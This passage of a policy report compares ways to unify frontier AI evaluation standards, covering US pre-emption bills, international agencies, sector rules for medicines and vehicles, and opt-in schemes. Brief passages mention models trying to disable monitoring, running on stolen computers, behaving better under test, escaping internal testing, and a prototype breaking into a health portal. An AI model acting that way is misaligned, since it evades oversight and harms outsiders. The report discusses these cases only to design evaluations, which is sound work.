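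Congress has also been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Critics objected that the ban would have replaced state rules with almost nothing. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to offer pre-emption of state laws in exchange for federal safety duties. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

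| | Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State law displaced | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | New substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting |
| State law left alone | General laws, common-law remedies, rules on use and deployment | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state purchasing |
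| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Outside checks | A licensed verifier every six months, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | A yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier reporting at least every six months for very large ones |
| Who licenses the verifiers | CAISI, turned into a regulator | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary may suspend development, release or internal use |
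| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

The scope of the draft's pre-emption depended on the words "specifically regulating" and "development". Bullock (2026), a lawyer who studies AI risk, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because, in practice, the ban regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state could not regulate training by banning the sale of models trained in ways it disapproved of.

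Bullock concludes that the draft would displace much more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. He thinks it would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace state laws on chatbots and children. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) likewise notes that a state may regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but if the company can comply only by retraining the model, the rule is arguably about development.

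The July bill mostly avoids this by naming the subjects it takes over. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. Trahan's office says the change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft's breadth. In exchange for the narrower scope, the states would lose the three-year limit on the bar to state laws, so a state that found the federal audits too weak could not wait for the bar to expire.

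The federal duties that would replace these laws are more demanding than California's. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have 14 days to answer the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to judge the answer. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

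The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days or, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. This was a large change from the June draft, which, as IAPP's *A view from DC* observed, relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over release. Verifiers must also examine a very large developer's internal use of its models, the stage in dispute in Europe, as well as the models it sells. The bill is less clear about risks that are serious but not imminent. A developer must describe how it will respond to a verifier's recommendations, but the bill leaves later regulations to decide when it must carry out that response.

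Timing is also a problem. The bar on state rules has no separate start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. Large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework for another year, and the duty to hire a verifier would start a year after the government licensed the first one. California's rules could lapse before much had replaced them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, whose comment appears on Capitol Releases, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. Any replacement regime would face the same problem, so each old rule should lapse only when its successor takes effect.

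The bill has not come close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day, with no further action as of September. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one and override only weaker ones. The full text has not appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The current bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will have to start again.

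Trahan's new version would no longer replace state rules, since California could add to the federal ones and companies would again face several sets of duties. It could also be hard to tell which rules are stricter. If a state required one audit a year with full access to the model, and federal law required two with less access, it isn't obvious which would protect the public better.

At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued for one national standard, mainly because differing state rules are costly for smaller firms. His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that pre-empting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The count is more reliable, though few of those laws concern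 testing frontier models.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended the states as places to try out rules. But he also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July bill divides responsibility in much the same way. The two sides of the pre-emption argument are closer than they appear on the part of AI law that a shared evaluation standard would cover.

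### One agency for the world

A global replacement would apply this logic to countries that share no constitution. The Call for Control asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI. People most often suggest modelling such an institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. An equivalent for AI would write the tests, send inspectors to developers and report violations.

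The argument for a single regime is that it would leave no gaps between national rules. The same threshold would apply everywhere to a model that is large enough for the EU's duties but too small for California's. Governments could not attract developers with lighter rules, since every country would have the same ones. Evaluators would run the hospital test once, under agreed conditions, and every country would know what the result meant.

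Nuclear inspection is an imperfect precedent for a single AI regime. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose to. An AI agency would have to reverse this arrangement, because most frontier models come from two of those five powers, and inspecting only the other countries would find little. The IAEA can also measure physical material. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no comparable unit exists for a model's ability to break into hospital computer systems.

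A treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on unwilling states, but the United States and China can each veto them. American legislation so far points away from a world agency. The June draft told officials to form coalitions on AI standards, but it excluded China unless the US Trade Representative certified that China complied with world trade rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An international agency's verdict could not stop an American model without a further act of Congress.

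Even if the major powers were willing, national security secrecy would limit what inspectors could see, just as it makes test results harder to share than incident warnings. The FRONTIER Act would let a large developer stop its own American auditor from taking notes or removing documents, on grounds that include national security. The US government would be unlikely to give an international inspector more freedom. An international agency could avoid this problem by checking less. For example, it could confirm only that a developer tested the model it released and followed its own rules about the result. That would be useful, but member states would not get scores they could compare.

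A treaty could also be slow to amend, which would leave mistakes in place. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, provides a small example. Officials may raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but may not lower it, even though the bill requires them to consider more efficient training, which would allow a developer to build a dangerous model with fewer operations. Congress could correct this with another law, but correcting the same mistake in a treaty could take the consent of dozens of governments. The usual answer is to keep the treaty short and put the tests and thresholds in annexes that experts can revise. The US bill does something similar for safety frameworks, whose minimum requirements officials must review every year. Annexes solve the problem only if governments let the experts change their obligations without a fresh vote, which is a larger transfer of power than joining the treaty.

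With one authority, an error in a test would also apply everywhere at once, and no other body would be checking the results, as the national institutes did when they caught the AI judges' mistakes in the joint exercises. The FRONTIER Act would again partly address this. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the government could order another assessment to reproduce a finding. A regime can therefore have a single enforcer and several tests. But its supporters would have to give up part of what they promised, because developers would no longer face one test and results from different verifiers would be harder to compare.

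There is better evidence for the loss of experimentation, at least within one country. Bullock points out that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. Illinois required outside audits before any federal bill to license auditors had become law. If Congress had imposed the ten-year ban in 2025, there would have been fewer state laws to copy.

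However, the experiments also showed what small authorities struggle to do. Bullock notes that xAI complied with California's law by publishing a cursory, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois the developer pays the auditor, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Small jurisdictions seem to be good at inventing rules, but a larger one may be needed to make them work. This favours letting states or countries go first and moving to a common regime later, though protection would be uneven in the meantime, which is hard to justify if the danger arrives early.

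### One body or many

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Cameron Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued for a distributed network instead of a central agency. Governments, standards bodies and groups such as the OECD would each contribute what they do best and adjust as the technology changes. This helps with the secrecy problem, since each government can decide what to share with whom. The network also doesn't need a treaty before it can start.

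A network can't compel anyone. In the nearest working example, the network of AI safety institutes, members can require a developer to give access only where their own law allows it. So a network works best when at least some members have that power at home, as the EU now does.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expected several institutions with overlapping memberships and tasks to emerge rather than a single world body. One might assess the science, another set standards and a third respond to emergencies. This arrangement can survive the loss of a member or an institution. If the United States left one body, the others would carry on, whereas a single agency might collapse.

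Overlap also has drawbacks. Developers and governments can choose whichever body has the weakest requirements, and small countries have to staff every forum or stay out of some. Kenya already has only a small part in the testing network, so three or four more bodies would probably not give it more influence. Overlapping bodies can also leave a gap that each assumes another has covered. Such a gap would be especially dangerous if it concerned who can order a developer to stop during an emergency. In the EU the Commission has that power, and under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would have it. No international body does, and a network or a set of overlapping institutions would still have to rely on the governments of the countries where the developer and its computers are.

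## Could the standard be unified one sector at a time?

Without a world body that can impose a standard, governments could start with one sector where their regulators already work together. A sector could be an industry that uses AI, such as medicine, transport or finance, where the standard would cover whether a product does its job safely. It could also be a hazard that evaluators test for, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, where the standard would cover what a model could do if misused or outside its operators' control, whatever its customers bought it for.

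### Medicines: a common procedure for some products

European countries share decisions about some medicines but not others. The European Medicines Agency's *Authorisation of medicines* describes the central procedure, in which a company makes one application to the agency, whose expert committee assesses the evidence and recommends for or against approval. The European Commission then makes a legally binding decision within 67 days. An approval is valid throughout the EU and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

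EU law makes the central approval route compulsory for certain products, including medicines made with particular biotechnological processes, according to the trade guide *What should you know about EU and US Drug Approval?*. Companies may also choose this route for other medicines, for example those that contain a new active substance or are a significant innovation. National authorities handle most generic and non-prescription medicines. To sell one of these in several countries, a company can ask other countries to recognise an existing approval, or apply to several at once with one country taking the lead. If the national authorities disagree, the European Medicines Agency makes a further assessment, according to EUPATI's *Legal bodies responsible for regulatory procedures*.

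In 2025 the agency recommended 104 medicines for human use, 38 of them with an active substance new to the EU, according to ESWI's *European Medicines Agency (EMA) 2025 annual report*. The great majority of new, innovative medicines now go through the central route, but many of them have no other option, so this isn't clear evidence that companies prefer it.

The evidence requirements are the same on every route, so a company can't get an easier test by going to a different authority. A sector standard for AI would need the same rule if it left some products to national regulators. Countries also kept the power to decide whether a clinical trial may take place on their territory and what their health systems will pay for. A country could likewise accept a common verdict that an AI prescribing tool is safe and still decide that its hospitals won't buy it. Any member state can also ask the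 agency to review an approved medicine that has come to look unsafe.

Under this arrangement, several authorities may contribute to one approval, but national and EU courts each review only decisions made at their own level. *From Integration to Exclusion*, a legal study of these procedures, describes the resulting gaps in judicial accountability. A company could struggle to find a court that can review both a national assessment and the EU decision that relied on it.

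Countries outside the EU would find the central procedure hard to copy, since it depends on the Commission's power to bind member states. The procedure's details may also change soon because a large reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026).

### Vehicles: the same rules under two agreements

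Vehicle regulators write technical rules together at a UN forum in Geneva, even when their countries don't accept each other's approvals. They do this under two separate agreements, and some countries belong to both.

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What countries share | Technical rules and each other's approvals | Technical rules only |
| Parties | 62, including the EU, Japan and the UK | Includes the EU, Japan and the UK, and also the US, Canada and China |
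| How a rule passes | Qualified majority, then adoption unless more than a fifth of parties object within six months | Consensus |
| Effect at home | Binds each party that has not objected or opted out of applying it | Each party must put the rule through its own regulatory process |

The 1958 agreement has had the most influence in Europe. According to a Council of the EU document, the EU decided to replace more than 50 of its own directives with rules written under the agreement.

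In June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with the same technical requirements under both agreements. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) record that 12 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU, approved the version under the 1998 agreement by consensus, while three others abstained. Officials from the United States, China, Canada, Japan, the UK and the European Commission co-chaired the drafting group. The United States and China have cooperated much less closely on frontier models.

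A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, record safety data and keep monitoring performance after sale. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on monitoring and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, according to the session reports at GlobalAutoRegs. Countries can agree on a safety case more easily than on a fixed test, because each manufacturer can bring evidence that suits its design. But a safety case leaves more to the judgement of the official who reads it, and under the 1958 agreement one lenient authority's approval could let a vehicle into dozens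 of markets.

By December 2026 the rules had not yet had much effect on the roads. A United Nations notice of 30 July (2026) gives parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, so that version can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. Even then the regulation won't automatically admit driverless cars to public roads, because states will issue the approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

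The 1998 version will probably produce similar but not identical national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the forum that its own regulation follows the common draft but adds more detailed provisions, while the United States said it would publish the draft for public comment. Manufacturers will be able to design for one set of basic requirements, but each of these countries will still check the vehicles itself.

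All this took about a decade, including 35 meetings of the drafting group in the last two years, and the next round of amendments may last until 2029. By contrast, frontier models change substantially within months. Vehicle regulators also had an easier task than evaluators of general-purpose models, because a car has one main job and people already do it. Nobody can say what a "competent human" would be for a model that writes poems, diagnoses illnesses and finds security flaws.

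### Which hazards could countries test for together?

Unifying the standard one hazard at a time suits general-purpose models better than unifying it one industry at a time, because a model that can break into a hospital network can do so whether its customers bought it for accounting or for homework. But countries are more ready to share tests for some hazards than for others.

Tests for cyberattacks seem closest to agreement. A computer can check whether a model copied a patient database, for example, so human markers have less to disagree about than they did in the joint tests of chat models. The national institutes have already run one joint exercise on cybersecurity. There is also a common template for presenting the results, described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It uses explicit steps of reasoning to link test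 results to the claim that a model cannot carry out harmful cyberattacks.

Countries would still have to keep the tasks themselves private, because a published task may end up in training data and distort later scores. They would need to share a set of tasks and replace it regularly, and some governments might withhold tasks based on weaknesses known only to their intelligence services.

Countries agree about the danger of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons but can share very little of the testing. Evaluators can't have someone make a pathogen to see whether a model helps, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as questions written by specialists. These questions may be dangerous to share, and those about nuclear weapons may also involve state secrets. Close allies might exchange such tests under their existing security arrangements. Other countries could receive only a finding, such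 as "this model gives a novice substantial help". They would have to trust it without seeing the method, even though countries normally build that trust by using the same method first.

Tests for loss of control need less secrecy, but evaluators disagree about what to measure. One team might count how often a model tries to switch off its monitoring, while another might test whether the model could keep itself running on stolen computers. A model may never try something it is able to do, and it may behave better than usual if it recognises a test. Lee and colleagues add that teams use the same terms for different claims. They also report that evaluators often lack a stable correct answer to score against, so they fall back on showing that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Countries could usefully exchange methods for these tests, but a common pass mark would be premature.

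Manipulation is probably furthest from having a common test, since laws such as SB 53 omit it. Even governments that want to test for it would have to agree on how to distinguish it from persuasion, which is partly a political question.

### One model, three products

A developer's general-purpose model might be used in three products. One drafts prescriptions for doctors to sign, another controls a robot that handles laboratory samples, and a third writes software. If countries had only industry standards, the medical and machinery regulators would each have to examine the same model, and the coding assistant might go unexamined because software development has no safety regulator of its own. If they had only hazard standards, evaluators might establish that the model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, but nobody would check whether it confused milligrams with micrograms.

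The EU regulates both AI models and the products built on them. The AI Office supervises the base model, meaning the general-purpose model, and the rules for each product depend on its use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, changed several of the boundaries.

| Product | Main EU rules | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription software | Medical device law and the AI Act together, if the software counts as a device that needs an outside check | National authorities |
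| Laboratory robot | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | National authorities |
| Coding assistant | Few specific duties under the AI Act | The AI Office if the same company makes the model and the assistant; otherwise usually national authorities |

The AI Office does not supervise every product that a model's developer sells. Even if the developer made the prescription software itself, national authorities would supervise it, because medical devices come under sector law. Financial supervisors also keep authority over many AI systems that banks provide. This arrangement preserves existing expertise, but two authorities may be responsible for different parts of one company's product.

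The two layers also need different evidence. Evaluators of a base model look for the worst it can do, while a medical regulator needs to know how the finished software performs with ordinary doctors and patients. If a hospital trial found 12 dangerous errors in 10,000 draft prescriptions and a hacking test found 19 break-ins in 50 attempts, neither result would help in judging the other risk. Evidence requirements also differ between industries. Medicines regulators expect trials in patients, while the new vehicle rules accept a safety case. The same base model could therefore count as well tested in one industry and poorly tested in another.

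Product makers depend on the developer for much of this evidence. The amended AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide, and adds fines for breaking this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. How much information and access a small maker of hospital software gets from a frontier developer may still depend on its bargaining power.

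The evidence can also go out of date without the product maker doing anything. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update its model outside the product owner's control. Medical regulators would then hold test results for prescription software that had since changed. They could insist that the hospital keep using the tested version, but the hospital would then miss security fixes. Repeating every product's tests after each update would be safer, but expensive if hundreds of products used the same model.

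Another choice is whether to put AI requirements in one general law or in each industry's own, and the EU has changed its approach for industrial machines. The original AI Act would have applied its high-risk requirements directly to the laboratory robot, alongside machinery law. The July amendments instead tell the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028, with a consistent level of protection. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. For medical devices the EU kept both laws, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can relax the Act's overlapping duties.

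A robot maker benefits from one main law and from inspectors who understand machines. But the AI requirements will exist in two places, and officials may revise and interpret them differently in each. Experienced regulators don't guarantee early protection either. The EU postponed its high-risk rules for all AI in regulated products until August 2028 because the technical standards were late and national systems for checking compliance weren't ready. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that machinery law still lacks harmonised standards for AI, though manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime.

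The most serious gap may lie between the two layers. Machinery inspectors would check whether the laboratory robot could injure a technician. The base model's evaluators might have tested its knowledge of biology without connecting it to any equipment, so neither group would have tested what the model could make with a robot that handles samples. To close the gap, product regulators would have to tell the base model's evaluators about such combinations, and the evaluators would have to test the model again with the new equipment. The contracts the AI Act requires mainly pass information from the developer to the product maker, but this information would need to go the other way.

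## How would an opt-in parallel scheme work?

In an opt-in parallel scheme, the choice to join can belong to states or to developers.

When states join, each government agrees to recognise the scheme's tests under its own law, as members of the 1958 vehicle agreement recognise each other's approvals. This can spare developers repeated tests, but each country's legislature usually has to act first. When developers join, they promise to meet a standard and let somebody check that they do. A few companies can start within weeks, but regulators in other countries need not accept the results.

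Because joining is voluntary, the scheme must give developers a reason to join. The obvious benefit is fewer repeated tests, though how much this helps depends on how many jurisdictions accept the shared test. A legislature can also make it harder to sue developers that pass. That protection generally applies only within the legislature's own jurisdiction, so a Californian law would probably not help a developer sued in Australia. Membership can ease market access if regulators accept it as evidence that a developer complies with a law it must follow anyway. Governments can also favour members when they award public contracts.

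### The insurance compact

The United States has a working insurance scheme that both states and companies choose to join. Each state regulates insurance, so a company with a new life insurance policy once needed approval from every state where it wanted to sell. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, an agreement among states, set up a commission that writes uniform standards for life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care policies. Since 2007, insurers have been able to file a policy once with the commission, whose staff check it against the standard. If the policy is approved, the insurer can sell it in the member states its filing covers. Insurers can still file state by state instead.

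A new standard needs the votes of two-thirds of the commission. A state can opt out of a standard by law or by regulation and remain a member for everything else. If it opts out by regulation, it must give notice within days of the standard's adoption and explain why the standard would not reasonably protect its residents.

More than 40 states have joined, and they account for roughly three-quarters of the national premiums for these products. California and New York, two of the largest markets, stayed out, so an insurer that wants to sell nationwide still has to make separate filings.

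The opt-out did not prevent a conflict in Colorado. The commission's standard let life insurers refuse to pay if a customer died by suicide within two years of buying a policy, while a Colorado statute allowed this for only one year. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature could not give an interstate body the power to override a state statute, so the one-year limit stood. A country whose constitution similarly limits delegation could join an AI scheme and later find that its courts would not apply the standard.

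The commission also has an easier job than an AI evaluator would, because its staff read a policy document that stays the same after approval and don't have to find out what the product can do.

### Licensed private overseers

The American policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a scheme that developers would join in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. It would work as follows:

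1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private overseers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each overseer publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer that wants to take part picks an overseer, meets its standards and undergoes an audit every year.
4. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's model can no longer sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongful injury.
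5. The overseer can withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the standards, and the commission can withdraw the overseer's licence for negligence.

Ball wants to replace lawsuits here because he expects them to produce poor standards. Judges and juries without expertise would decide what counts as reasonable care, one accident at a time, and a single ruling could disrupt the whole industry. He points out that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. But he concedes that industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so he thinks the protection has to come with oversight.

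The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or claims under civil rights and consumer protection law. It would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as Ball's example of a model that escapes from internal testing and harms outsiders. The OpenAI prototype that broke into the Australian health portal would probably have fallen into this category. Legislators could narrow the protection further, for example by removing it when damage exceeds $500 million.

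Under this arrangement, someone injured through misuse would lose a possible source of compensation. Ball notes that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. His plan does not include a similar fund.

He designed the overseers to work across US state lines, and he thinks private bodies cross national borders more easily than governments do. A single overseer could serve several countries if each licensed it, but each country would also have to change its liability law.

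California lawmakers considered a version of this bargain but removed most of the reward. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in May of that year. Under that version, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that October that Fathom, which backed the bill and where Ball was a fellow, planned a refined version with a different type of legal protection.

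The governor signed a much weaker text on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, an audit done under an approved standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. Verifiers may charge market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how it will choose them. The software industry group BSA had called the scheme premature because California has no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI.

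Other states are moving cautiously. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study of independent verification, and it later said that Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill with a voluntary pilot. No state has yet shown whether a legal reward on the scale Ball proposed would persuade developers to join.

### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his inspiration from legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their model, first published in 2019, developers must buy oversight and can choose only who provides it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in existing approaches. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and when they leave the details to industry, private companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

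Under their model, a government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, which compete for developers' business. Each regulator works out what its customers must do to achieve the outcome. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) gives the example of a government requiring that an AI model make it no easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Each regulator would then devise its own tests for this. A developer in good standing with a licensed regulator would be in good standing with the government, and one without a regulator would face penalties.

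Countries, unlike developers, could opt in. A private regulator could hold licences in five countries and run the hospital network test once for all of them. If the model broke into the network in 19 of 50 attempts, the regulator could compare that result with each country's limit and report a verdict for each. Governments could also agree to recognise each other's licensed regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that a country with unusual requirements might have to pay more or do the work itself.

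Their model is most convincing where a government can count the outcome. A bank regulator can check how many fraudulent payments got through last year. Nobody can do this for a biological attack that has never happened, so the government would have to judge whether each private regulator's tests were any good. That takes much of the expertise the model is supposed to save the government from needing. Hadfield agrees that governments would need technical staff, but expects them to need different skills, or perhaps less skill, than if they regulated developers directly.

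### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code is the clearest example of market access as a reward. The Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to developers of models that pose systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each new model, it identifies the risks, runs evaluations and compares the findings with limits it has set itself. It then reports to the AI Office, and after release it monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

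About two dozen companies signed in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list contained no major Chinese developer.

Signing the Code gives a company a predictable way to comply with a law that binds it anyway, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta did not sign, but it still has the legal duties behind the Code. The Code is therefore a weak guide to how many developers would join a scheme with no law behind it.

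The Code lists many steps but lets signatories set their own limits, so two of them could get the same result on a hacking test and make different decisions about release. No government outside the EU has to accept anything done under the Code, although an equivalence clause in another jurisdiction's law could change that.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created the American scheme. Officials develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the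 government choose together. These partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

Developers were already cooperating under their testing agreements with CAISI. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

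Developers probably could not safely refuse to join. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from late June, argues that the order had created a licensing system in practice. It cites the government's action against Anthropic's Fable and the release of OpenAI's GPT 5.6, which appeared to be going only to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The post also complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to satisfy it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in name only. TechTarget (2026) adds that companies with government contracts may find they have to take part. Part of the reward for joining seems to be avoiding trouble.

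Companies that met officials at the White House in August agreed to detailed rules that the administration did not plan to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the rules cover only closed models, which users can't download. During the review, the rules would limit employees' access to the model and require the developer to keep it in a high-security environment with a log of who used it. Several government offices would take part in the review.

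Other countries can't adopt the standard unless they can read it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that, as of mid-October, it was also unclear whether the rules stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the rules do stop them, European evaluators might have to wait for the American review to finish. The EU Code's recommended 20 business days would then follow the American 30 days, and a release could take about two months to clear both.

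The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the scheme because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It also finds no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the evaluation standards, and that the US standards agency publish criteria for partners. This would help a foreign government judge the quality of the American tests even if the tests stayed secret.

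On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and aim for a first committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

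The accord carries no penalties, and the auditors will check each company's own controls, so it gives foreign regulators few comparable results. Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the accord resembles pledges many of the same companies made in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that voluntary promises would not be enough.

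### When would a developer join?

A calculation in invented units shows how the rewards interact. Suppose five jurisdictions each charge a developer 2 for their own test, so staying outside the scheme costs 10. The shared test is more thorough and costs 6. If *k* of the five jurisdictions accept it, the developer pays 6 for the shared test and 2 for each jurisdiction that still wants its own:

cost of joining = 6 + 2(5 − *k*)

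This is less than 10 only if *k* is greater than 3, so at least four of the five jurisdictions must accept the test. If joining also brings legal protection that the developer values at 3, only two need to accept it.

| Jurisdictions that accept the shared test | Cost of joining | Cost after legal protection worth 3 | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
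| 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

The scheme is therefore hard to start. The first three governments to accept the shared test would attract no developers unless they also offered protection, and a government has little reason to change its law for a scheme nobody uses. The insurance compact dealt with a similar problem by barring its commission from adopting standards until 26 states, or states with more than 40% of premiums, had joined. Governments could likewise promise to accept a shared AI test once three others had made the same promise.

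The example also assumes that all five jurisdictions demand a test, which is not yet true. If the EU charged 2 and the rest charged nothing, staying out would cost 2 and joining would cost 6, or 3 after legal protection, so a developer interested only in cost would stay out. Until more countries require outside testing, savings on repeated tests are unlikely to persuade many developers to join, and a scheme would have to rely on contracts, legal protection or pressure.

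### Would only careful developers join?

Critics of voluntary schemes object that the developers most in need of checking will stay out. In the same example, suppose a careless developer would have to spend another 5 on better safeguards to pass the shared test. Even if all five jurisdictions accepted the test, joining would cost it 11, compared with 10 for staying out, so it would not join. A careful rival would join and pay 6. Legal protection worth 3 would cut the careless developer's cost to 8, and it would join. If only four jurisdictions accepted the test, joining would cost it 10 even with that protection, the same as staying out, so it would have no reason to join.

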